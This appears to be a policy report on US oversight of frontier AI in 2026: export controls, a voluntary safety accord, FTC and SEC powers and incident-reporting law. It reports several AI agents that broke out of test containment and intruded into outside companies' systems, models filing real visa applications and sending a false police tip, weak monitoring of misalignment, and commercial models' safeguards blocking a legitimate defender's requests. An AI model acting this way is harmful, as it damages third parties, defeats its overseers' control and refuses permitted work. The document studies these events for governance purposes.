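Critics on the left and the right concluded that the government had begun to license frontier models without a statute. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks the government's steps together amounted to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. It is most worried that a president could use the power against his enemies. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) objected that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval. The R Street Institute, which favors free markets, asked whether officials could now shut down an American model whenever someone reported a flaw.

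Kessler's testimony at the July hearing gave the critics some support. Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary program. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order. Despite the order's no-licensing clause, officials can call a program voluntary and still threaten to limit the distribution of a company's models if it stays out.

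The Defense Department also put pressure on Anthropic. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to permit "all lawful uses" of its Claude models, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He threatened either to label the company a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel its services. Anthropic would not drop its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth then applied the label and barred defense contractors from doing business with Anthropic, while President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. On August 27 the court held these measures unlawful. It found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and that a four-page memorandum contained the entire rationale.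 But *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. The majority thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing national security work. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins, 2026). The designation concerns government purchasing and does not stop public sales of a model, but other developers could see how expensive a quarrel with the administration might become.

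Defenders of the administration can point out that OpenAI had no legal duty to agree and that the government imposed export controls on only one developer, for less than three weeks. The government also had a real danger to manage. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis conceded that the order might reflect a legitimate cybersecurity concern, but thought it might also be disproportionate. The Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly. Anthropic itself wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models under a transparent statutory process.

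The danger justifies some government action, but it does not show that participation was voluntary. Sacks's defense of the order supports the critics on this point. By his account, officials asked Anthropic to fix or withdraw a model, the company refused, and the department then compelled it to comply. OpenAI received a request within two weeks of that order. It may have agreed because it shared the government's concerns, but it could hardly have ignored what had just happened to its main competitor.

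"Licensing" still describes the two cases imperfectly. The Anthropic order was closer to the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX, since the government stepped in after the model was already on sale. The GPT-5.6 case was closer to drug approval, because the public had to wait for officials to agree. The administration had acquired some of the control that comes with licensing, but without the published standards, deadline and way to appeal that would protect companies in a normal licensing system.

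The terms on which Anthropic got its models back also covered more than the reported jailbreak. In the June 26 letter, Lutnick noted that the company had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Four days later Anthropic promised designated agencies earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with the tests and a significant amount of computing power. It made the new promises during negotiations over a product that the government was keeping off the market, though it had cooperated with federal testers for almost two years and may have wanted to expand that work anyway.

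### Published controls as an alternative

Rasser (2026) argues in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the United States lacks proportionate remedies for flaws in frontier models, so officials use blunt measures. Just Security similarly wrote in June that the department might have no option but private orders to individual companies unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. Several bills before Congress would create a lawful power to block a model.

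BIS could also do more under existing law. Mayer Brown suggests that it publish a control in a temporary category of the export list, known as 0Y521, once it has identified the technical features that concern it. BIS used this category in January 2020 for certain AI software that analyzes satellite images. It described the software in a public rule and required a license for every destination except Canada. A similar rule for frontier models would let developers see in advance which features trigger a control. However, hacking ability is harder to define than image-analysis software, and the rule would not resolve whether remote use counts as an export.

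In November 2026 BIS published a rule on remote access to chips. Overseas data centers now need a license for advanced American chips if they will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Because the rule controls the supply of hardware, BIS did not have to claim that logging in to a distant computer is itself an export. The rule does not set a standard for access to models such as Fable 5.

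## The September 2026 White House accord and who could enforce it

On September 29, 2026, three months after the Commerce Department lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a short set of voluntary promises about how the companies will control and audit their own models, so unlike export controls, it needed no legal authority. It sets no penalties, and no agency enforces it. A company that breaks a promise could still be held liable under older laws on deceptive business practices and disclosure to investors, but mainly if it misled customers or shareholders.

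### Six companies and four layers

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The White House now lists xAI under SpaceX, its parent company. Microsoft did not sign, although it has a testing agreement with CAISI. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", which explains the accord's name.

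The fullest account of the wording is in webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what the company's models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, a promise that followed several such incidents at the signatories.
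2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from the internal and external auditors. It must make sure that the company deals with what they find.

The accord covers more than Executive Order 14409 in some ways, since it adds biological and chemical risks and its controls begin during training. But it does not give federal testers access to a model or set a standard that the controls must meet.

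The missing standard weakens the audit. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what the controls are intended to do. If a company designs a filter to stop 90% of requests for help with making a pathogen, and it stops 90%, the auditor could report that the control works. Yet 1,000 of every 10,000 such requests would get through, when a biosecurity expert might want no more than ten to do so.

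Financial audits have a similar structure but are governed by much more law. An auditor compares a public company's accounts with published accounting rules, and a federal oversight board inspects the auditors. Congress created the board in 2002 after the Enron scandal. AI auditing has no comparable set of agreed rules. The signatories may eventually write one, since they promised to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices.

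Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The agreement carries no penalty for a missed deadline (Faisal 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). It is probably not an enforceable contract either, because the government appears to promise nothing in return and a court would struggle to decide whether controls were "robust".

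The signatories accepted that it might make sense to turn these steps into law later. They disagreed with some of the president's allies about how much the accord settled. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

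### The task force that oversees the accord

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

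The task force must write a report on the risks and opportunities of AI that also determines what the federal government should be responsible for, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. Gold (2026), in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, counts its 120-day deadline from October 15, when the members adopted their charter at their first official meeting, so the report would be due on February 12, 2027. The task force also asked the president's council of science advisers to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability".

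*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and Cairncross, the national cyber director, were to run a working group on the accord. Michael was to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. That week the leaders told companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

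A charter cannot give the task force power to punish a company that ignores this warning. Any pressure has to come from the agencies its members lead. Clayton's office coordinates the intelligence agencies and does not regulate commercial software. Michael's department can withhold contracts. Ferguson chairs the only one of the four agencies with broad power to investigate companies and demand answers from them, but the commission must vote before he can use the most important parts of that power.

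On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on the accord's first dates, which the White House then published. The table combines the dates reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* with the accord's reporting lines.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan for putting them in place by December 31, 2026; have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027 | The plan should be public; the companies have not promised to publish the standards |
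| Internal team | Form it by December 31, 2026 | The board committee |
| External auditor | Hire one by December 31, 2026 | The board committee |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet by January 31, 2027, to review compliance | The company itself |

Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish. An auditor hired on December 31 may also have to wait a month for minimum standards to check. The board committee is supposed to meet by the day those standards are due, so the first review of compliance will probably take place without a completed audit. The task force's report is due less than two weeks after that deadline and may therefore contain little evidence about whether the accord works.

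### Who sees the auditors' findings

The auditors report to the board committee. Neither the accord nor the December dates require them to report to the government or the public. Michael's warning system may give officials more information, but that information would come from the companies and concern incidents rather than audit results.

Some confidentiality makes sense for audits, as it does for CAISI's test results, and employees may speak more openly to an auditor who will not publish everything they say. But a company could release a short signed conclusion without the supporting detail, as public companies do with their financial audits. The accord promises to give customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", and without that conclusion they would have to take the company's word.

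The Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, by a former chief AI officer of the NSA, says that self-regulation can be effective, but that safety, security and public trust also require collaboration with the government and others. The auditors' reports would be an obvious thing to share, since CAISI could, for example, compare them with its own tests and ask a developer about any differences.

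Two of the signatories already had outside evaluators working inside their companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given employee-like access to six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

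OpenAI described a similar program in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI systems. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask to delay publication. The scope may matter more than the redactions, because an assessor cannot report problems in areas it did not examine.

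Both arrangements could presumably count toward the accord, which allows either an "auditor or evaluator". They also give the public more information than the accord does, since the assessors can publish their findings. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners that bank regulators station inside large banks. The daily access is similar, but the legal position is different. A bank examiner has a statutory right to be there, reports to an agency that can give the bank orders, and generally keeps the findings from the public. METR can publish its findings, but it works at Anthropic by permission and reports to no such agency.

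METR's work showed how much the withheld material can matter. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models acting against their developers' intentions. In its *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

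METR had also seen examples that the public version left out, and they led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the public version would have been too optimistic, including federal officials, because no law entitles them to the missing examples. METR could at least tell the public that those examples had lowered its opinion of the monitoring, whereas an auditor who reports only to a board committee could not.

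Redactions can also cover the main evidence. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason to keep the evidence from the public, since publishing ways to speed up AI research could be dangerous, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence from a federal agency with secure facilities. However, no agency has a clear right to demand it for a safety review.

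### The FTC and deceptive promises

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead people acting reasonably about something that matters to their decisions. The agency does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

A voluntary promise can become enforceable. For years the Commerce Department has run programs that let American companies receive personal data from Europe if they publicly commit to certain privacy principles. Companies join by choice, but the FTC has brought many cases against firms that falsely claimed to take part. An AI developer that advertised an independent auditor it had never hired would risk a similar case. The FTC could use the accord to help show that the claim mattered to buyers, because the signatories wrote that the audits would give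 customers confidence.

A company that simply missed the December 31 deadline would be harder to pursue, because failing to keep a promise does not by itself make the promise deceptive. The FTC's case would be stronger if the company had never intended to comply or kept telling customers that it was complying. Vague wording would also make enforcement harder. The FTC could easily prove that a company had no auditor, but it would have trouble proving that its controls were not "robust".

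Section 5 can also push companies to test their products. The FTC expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims about what they sell. In 2024 it accused DoNotPay of never testing whether its self-described "robot lawyer" performed as well as a human lawyer, and the company agreed to pay $193,000. If a frontier developer claimed that its model never helped anyone build a weapon, the FTC could ask for the tests behind the claim, but the ban on deception wouldn't require such tests from a developer that didn't make the claim.

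The first violation of section 5 usually leads to an order rather than a fine. Once an order is in force, each further violation can bring a civil penalty of more than $50,000. For example, Facebook, now Meta, settled charges in 2012 that it had broken its privacy promises. In 2019 the FTC found that it had violated that settlement, and the company agreed to pay $5 billion.

The 2019 order also resembles the accord's four layers, but it is legally binding. Facebook had to run a privacy program, appoint compliance officers, hire an independent assessor and set up an independent privacy committee on its board. The FTC had a say in the choice of assessor and could obtain the assessments, and Mark Zuckerberg had to certify personally that the company was complying. A similar order on AI safety could legally bind a signatory to its promises for 20 years. But the FTC could impose one only after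 a violation, and Facebook's 2019 order came seven years after its original, weaker settlement.

The ban on unfair practices applies even when a company has made no promise. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, that they cannot reasonably avoid it, and that its benefits do not outweigh it. The commission has used this test against companies with careless data security, and it might try the same argument against a developer that released a dangerous model with hardly any safeguards. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), an appeals court limited this approach by throwing out an order requiring a medical laboratory to overhaul its data security, because the order did not specify what the company had to do. An order to make a frontier model "reasonably safe" would be open to the same objection, especially while no federal safety standard exists.

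### Compulsory reports under section 6(b)

Section 6(b) of the same act may be the FTC's best tool for learning about frontier developers. It lets the commission order companies to file written answers about their business, conduct, practices and management, even if the commission does not suspect them of breaking the law.

On September 11, 2025, the commission used it to study companion chatbots, focusing on risks to children and teenagers. It sent orders to seven companies: Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The orders asked how the companies approved their chatbots' characters, made money from users' attention and handled personal data. They also asked how the companies measured, tested for and monitored harm before and after deployment. Four groups that later signed the accord therefore had to answer federal questions about their safety testing, at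 least for one kind of product. Ferguson was already the commission's chairman.

The commission could probably send a similar order to the six signatories, asking whether each had hired an auditor, what the auditor had examined and found, and what the board committee had done about the findings. A federal paperwork law generally requires White House approval for identical questions to ten or more respondents, and six companies would fall below that threshold. The answers would give the government the information that the accord leaves with company boards.

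Even with such an order, the public might see only a summary, because the FTC may not publish trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The process can also be slow. In January 2024 the commission sent section 6(b) orders about AI partnerships to five companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff published their report a year later. A frontier model may be out of date within that time. Like the information power in the Defense Production Act, section 6(b) does not let officials run the model themselves.

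The administration would also have to want an inquiry. Ferguson's role on the task force gives the accord's overseers a direct link to an agency with enforcement powers, so companies may be more careful. But he serves there under a president who has told the industry to police itself. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the administration's AI Action Plan called for a review of orders that burdened AI innovation. Having withdrawn one AI order on those grounds, the commission may hesitate to build a case on a one-page voluntary accord.

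### What investors must be told

The SEC requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Before first selling shares to the public, a company files a registration statement, usually on Form S-1. Investors who lose money can sue the company over a material falsehood in that document without proving that it meant to deceive them.

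Anthropic's S-1 shows how these rules can lead a company to disclose safety information. According to Basu, who cited Reuters, a leaked version described a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In an amended S-1 of November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met a threshold in its own safety policy for AI that accelerates AI progress. The threshold is met if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. Anthropic based its conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

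METR had published its estimate of the acceleration five days earlier and had also said that Anthropic's August risk report understated the effect. The S-1 and METR's estimate do not necessarily conflict, because METR measured progress on one kind of task while Anthropic applied a threshold it had written itself. But an investor could not easily reconcile them without the redacted evidence. If the SEC suspected that the filing was misleading, it could open an investigation and subpoena the internal data. The investigation would cover whether Anthropic had misled investors, not whether the acceleration was safe.

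The main limit of securities law is that SEC staff review an S-1 for adequate disclosure and do not decide whether the business is a good idea. A company can warn investors that its product might endanger humanity and then lawfully sell them shares. The threshold in Anthropic's filing comes from its own policy, which it can change. Anthropic would have to be truthful about the change if it mattered to investors, but the SEC could not require it to keep the old threshold.

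Incident disclosure has a similar limit. A rule that the SEC adopted in 2023 requires a public company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The attorney general can allow a delay if disclosure would seriously threaten national security or public safety. The rule concerns unauthorized events that endanger the company's own systems or data, and was not written for a model that damages only someone else's.

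Materiality also measures importance to investors, not to the people who might be hurt. A $100 million loss is only 0.005% of the value of a $2 trillion company. The SEC rejects a purely numerical test, so reputational damage or a likely government ban could still make a small loss material. A near miss that cost nothing and stayed secret might not be material, even if it revealed a serious flaw in the model's safeguards.

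Private companies fall outside most of the regular reporting rules. Sam Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its own share sale until it could make "confident safety decisions", Basu reported. That may be good for safety, but it also delays the public reports OpenAI would have to file. Until then, the ban on fraud protects people who buy its shares privately, although those buyers can receive information that the public does not.

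Both agencies can punish a specific statement more easily than a vague one, so a careful company lawyer might advise a signatory to announce on December 31 that it has hired an auditor but say as little as possible about what the auditor will check.

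## The 2026 AI intrusions: which federal body had to be told

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed or confirmed that models they were testing had entered other organizations' computer systems. No general federal law required them to tell an agency. Their federal contracts may have required it in some cases, but there is no public sign of that. Officials still heard about the best-documented intrusion within days, partly because the victim contacted law enforcement.

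### How long disclosure took

On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reported the breach to law enforcement but did not know which model was responsible.

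The models were OpenAI's. In its technical report of August 26, OpenAI said the breach lasted from July 11 to 13, a few days after agents in its cybersecurity tests first reached the public internet. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. An alert on July 19 led OpenAI's staff to look at their own tests. They connected the tests to the breach on July 20 and told the public on July 21, ten days after the breach began.

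Nearly all of that time passed before OpenAI knew its models were involved. OpenAI (2026) said in July that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Sources told Reuters that the company noticed only after someone notified the FBI, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement at least three days before OpenAI's alert.

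Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the internet without permission. On June 27 responders traced suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test did not have to stop. On July 5 they found that an internal system was seriously compromised, and two days later the company resumed its cyber tests. The public learned these details only from the August report.

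The other developers' disclosures followed within weeks. CNN reported the Meta case in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), and The Indian Express reported the Google case in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

| Developer | Outside organizations affected | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, plus accounts on four other services | Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16; OpenAI identified its models as the source on July 21 |
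| Anthropic | Three organizations in the first disclosure, then a fourth case | Anthropic disclosed the cases between July 30 and September 9 |
| Meta | One company | Meta confirmed the case in August |
| Google | Three companies | Google confirmed the case in September |

British government testers reported a case that is not among Anthropic's four. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic wrote that it had told the models they were in a simulation. It found that the models had discounted evidence to the contrary and pursued their tasks recklessly, but had not tried to hide what they did.

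*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes several other unintended actions that Anthropic disclosed in October. Between May and August, a model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website when it was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In July another model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October, and they criticized the delay.

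### Federal duties after the Hugging Face breach

The table shows the position in July 2026 for the developer and the victim.

| Source of a possible duty | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 law on incident reports to CISA | None yet | None yet |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | No duty to report, but a possible subject of investigation | No duty to report; it contacted law enforcement by choice |
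| Federal contracts | A report if the breach affected certain defense information or systems | The same, if it had such a contract |

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but its main reporting requirement has not taken effect. CISA missed an October 2025 deadline to finish the rule that would implement it. The agency sent a final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, where it was still under review on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report incidents to CISA. Once it does, covered companies will have 72 hours to report a qualifying incident after they reasonably believe it occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment.

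The law applies to companies in 16 critical infrastructure sectors, as Inside Privacy's *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rule for Critical Infrastructure* notes. Information technology is one of them. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover most companies in those sectors that are not small businesses, so it would probably include the leading AI developers and might include Hugging Face. The final rule could be narrower, because many commenters asked for that.

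A bigger limit is that a company reports when it becomes a victim, as the law firm Wiley explains in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). If the rule had covered Hugging Face and the company had recognized the breach on July 13, its report would have been due on July 16. CISA would have learned that an AI agent had attacked the company, but not that the agent came from OpenAI, because Hugging Face did not know. OpenAI might have had to file a separate report, since its agents also took control of parts of its own research network. But it is unclear whether a company's own test can count as an unauthorized intrusion into its systems.

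The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorized access to a computer a crime, but it does not require anyone to report an intrusion. Its practical use in July was to give the FBI a reason to investigate. Prosecuting OpenAI would be difficult. The act requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended to hack Hugging Face, as Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* points out. Alston & Bird (2026) observed that the conduct would be a crime if a human had done it knowingly, but that the question is more complex for an autonomous agent. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treated the liability of OpenAI and Anthropic as an open question.

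The missed warnings might help a prosecutor show that OpenAI was careless. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the company's handling of the test "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). But even the act's provision on reckless damage requires intentional access. A company also does not usually commit a crime by staying silent about a possible offense. A separate federal law punishes people who conceal a felony, but courts require some active step to hide it.

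Federal contracts can impose a firmer duty. A standard Defense Department clause gives contractors 72 hours to report a cyber incident that affects certain sensitive defense information or the systems that hold it. OpenAI is a defense contractor, but it said the July breach did not affect its products or its customers' data. If the research network held no such defense information, the clause probably did not apply. Outsiders cannot confirm this without knowing what was on the network and what else OpenAI's contracts require.

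Apart from any duty under its contracts, OpenAI could choose which federal officials to tell and when. Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment* reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, received a briefing. The FBI would not tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had told federal authorities about the incident. OpenAI's account of its initial response mentions lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike and the affected companies, but no federal agency.

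OpenAI promised to share its technical report with "relevant government authorities", according to Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*. But OpenAI decided what the published version would contain. Hawley, who chairs a Senate subcommittee, opened an inquiry in September and complained that the company had redacted many important details.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages companies to voluntarily share information about cyber threats with the government by protecting them from some liability when they do. It does not require incident reports (JD Supra, *On the Sixth Day of Data*), and Congress has so far extended it only temporarily. In November 2026, associations of infrastructure operators asked Congress to renew it for another ten years (Geller 2026, *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing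 law*).

### The gap that critics describe

The case for new legislation rests on three premises: developers have no general duty to report dangerous capabilities or incidents to a federal agency, they have no general duty to submit their models to government tests, and the agencies that understand the models mostly cannot compel a developer to act.

Officials can demand answers under the Defense Production Act or the FTC's powers, but first they have to know there is something to ask about. In October the White House task force on AI said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, though no statute requires them to.

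The day after the task force's first formal meeting, NIST, the NSA and CISA published guidance on preparing for incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. It defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident can count even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also covers near misses and sets up channels for reporting both incidents and near misses to the three agencies, but Hoefer notes that the practices are voluntary.

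CIRCIA will reduce the reporting gap for intrusions once its rule takes effect, but it will do much less to require disclosure of what models can do. If a developer finds in its own laboratory that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks, it has nothing to report under CIRCIA because there has been no intrusion and there is no victim.

The premise about testing also holds, and De Mooy agrees with it, but the July breach is weak evidence that a mandate would have helped. One of the two models involved was GPT-5.6, which the administration cleared for a broad launch on July 8, the day OpenAI's agents reached the internet. The other model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a duty to test models before release would not have covered it.

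All four developers' intrusions also happened during tests. A mandate that increased testing of hacking abilities, without rules for containing the models, could cause more such incidents. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, responded to the breach by seeking containment language in the FRONTIER Act (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

The mismatch between expertise and power exists at CAISI, the NSA and BIS, but not at the FBI, which has skilled cyber investigators and can compel evidence when it has grounds to suspect a crime. CISA will also gain some power when the CIRCIA rule takes effect, because the law lets it subpoena a covered company that fails to report. The mismatch is therefore most serious before a model has harmed anyone, which is also when a warning would be most useful.

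### The reply that existing law may be enough

On December 2, 2026, the House Oversight Committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on these questions. Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, noted that laws already prohibit fraud, theft and unauthorized access to computers. He said he wanted to know "where our existing laws are inadequate" before Congress wrote new ones, according to White's *US House subcommittee weighs AI policy options amid growing cyber incidents*. He also worried that hasty rules might duplicate existing ones.

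Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former FTC chief technologist, pointed to the FTC's power to investigate developers' data security. Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the subcommittee, suggested that private organizations might need to lead efforts to strengthen safeguards.

The government can also require reporting in its AI contracts without a new statute, and some industries already have short reporting deadlines. Banks, for example, must notify their federal regulator within 36 hours of a serious computer incident. A supporter of existing law could say that the government should enforce these duties and finish the CIRCIA rule before adding new duties for AI developers.

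The July breach partly supports this view. Hugging Face went to law enforcement without a legal duty to do so, and OpenAI made its announcement a day after it identified its models as the source. A requirement to report within several days of discovery would not have made that announcement earlier.

But the breach also provides an answer to Burlison's question. The criminal law he cited punishes intentional access, and OpenAI's staff did not intend any. Contract terms protect the government's own information and systems, and the bank rule requires a report of a serious incident from the affected bank, not from the developer of the model that caused it. None of these laws entitled an agency to be told about the warnings that OpenAI's staff had seen in May, June and early July. Even Chilson said that if current law "gives developers too little reason to avoid catastrophic harms", regulators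 could establish a clearly defined duty to take reasonable steps against grave risks.

Two other witnesses favored reporting requirements. Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation called mandatory safeguards, such as testing and incident reports, the easiest way to improve safety and accountability. Nicholas Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology said that until CIRCIA takes effect, private-sector incidents "might be reported in some soda straw way". His point applies to AI developers too, because each official may hear about a different part of the same event.

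New duties might also slow defenders down. Sam Rubin of the security company Palo Alto Networks told the subcommittee that attacks now produce too much data, too quickly, for people to handle without AI. In the first days after an attack, the people who understand it best are also trying to stop it, and writing a detailed report takes them away from that work. Overlapping rules make this worse, which is why many comments on the CIRCIA proposal asked for closer alignment with other federal requirements.

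When Hugging Face tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. A law that made developers more cautious about every request involving hacking could leave more victims in this position. That risk is a good argument against badly designed safeguards, but a weak one against a short report to the government. The burden of reporting depends mostly on how much the first report has to contain and whether several agencies will accept the same one.

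### The AI Incident Reporting Act

A House bill by Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would fill part of the gap without creating a licensing system. Announcing it, his office argued that the country had lacked a clear way "to learn when something goes wrong", according to Capitol Releases. Under the text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have 180 days to decide which models could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The developers of those models would then have to report certain events and capabilities. The procedure would be as follows:

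1. The developer would report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a reportable event had occurred. Commerce would have to set a faster schedule for imminent or ongoing risks of serious harm.
2. The first report could be incomplete, and the developer would add material facts as they emerged.
3. If the risk was imminent or ongoing, Commerce would inform congressional leaders and the chairs of six committees within 48 hours of receiving the report. In other cases it would have 30 days.

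Reportable events would include a model's attempts to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorized access to systems, and credible attempts to steal a model's weights. A developer would also have to report that a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, even if nobody had misused it. Near misses would count if only luck or an outsider's action had prevented serious harm. The bill would therefore cover the hospital example that CIRCIA would miss.

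The seven-day deadline's effect on the July breach would have depended on when the period began. OpenAI linked its models to the Hugging Face breach on July 20, so a deadline based on that discovery would have been July 27, six days after the company told the public. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a version of the broader FRONTIER Act would have shortened the period to 72 hours, but that deadline would also have fallen after the announcement. If the compromise that OpenAI's staff found on July 5 had been reportable, its deadline would have been July 12, in the middle of the breach, and Commerce could then have asked why the company had resumed its cyber tests. In the Philadelphia case, a deadline that starts at discovery would have helped little, because most of the delay came before Anthropic noticed the tip.

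The bill's exception for tests might cause disputes. A developer would not have to report behavior that arose solely from an evaluation designed to produce it, as long as the model was not in production and the behavior did not indicate what the model would do in deployment. OpenAI could claim the exception by citing its finding that models can be over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they run with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. Commerce could reply that the company had designed its test to measure attacks on assigned targets, not on Hugging Face. The word "solely" supports Commerce's reading, but the department would do better to settle the point in its rules than during an incident.

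A developer may also worry that a candid report will be used against it. Hoefer points out that the details most useful for preventing another incident can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor prove what a company knew. The bill would keep reports out of lawsuits and exempt them from public records requests. It would also bar governments from using them to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Plaintiffs and prosecutors could still bring cases based on evidence they obtained independently.

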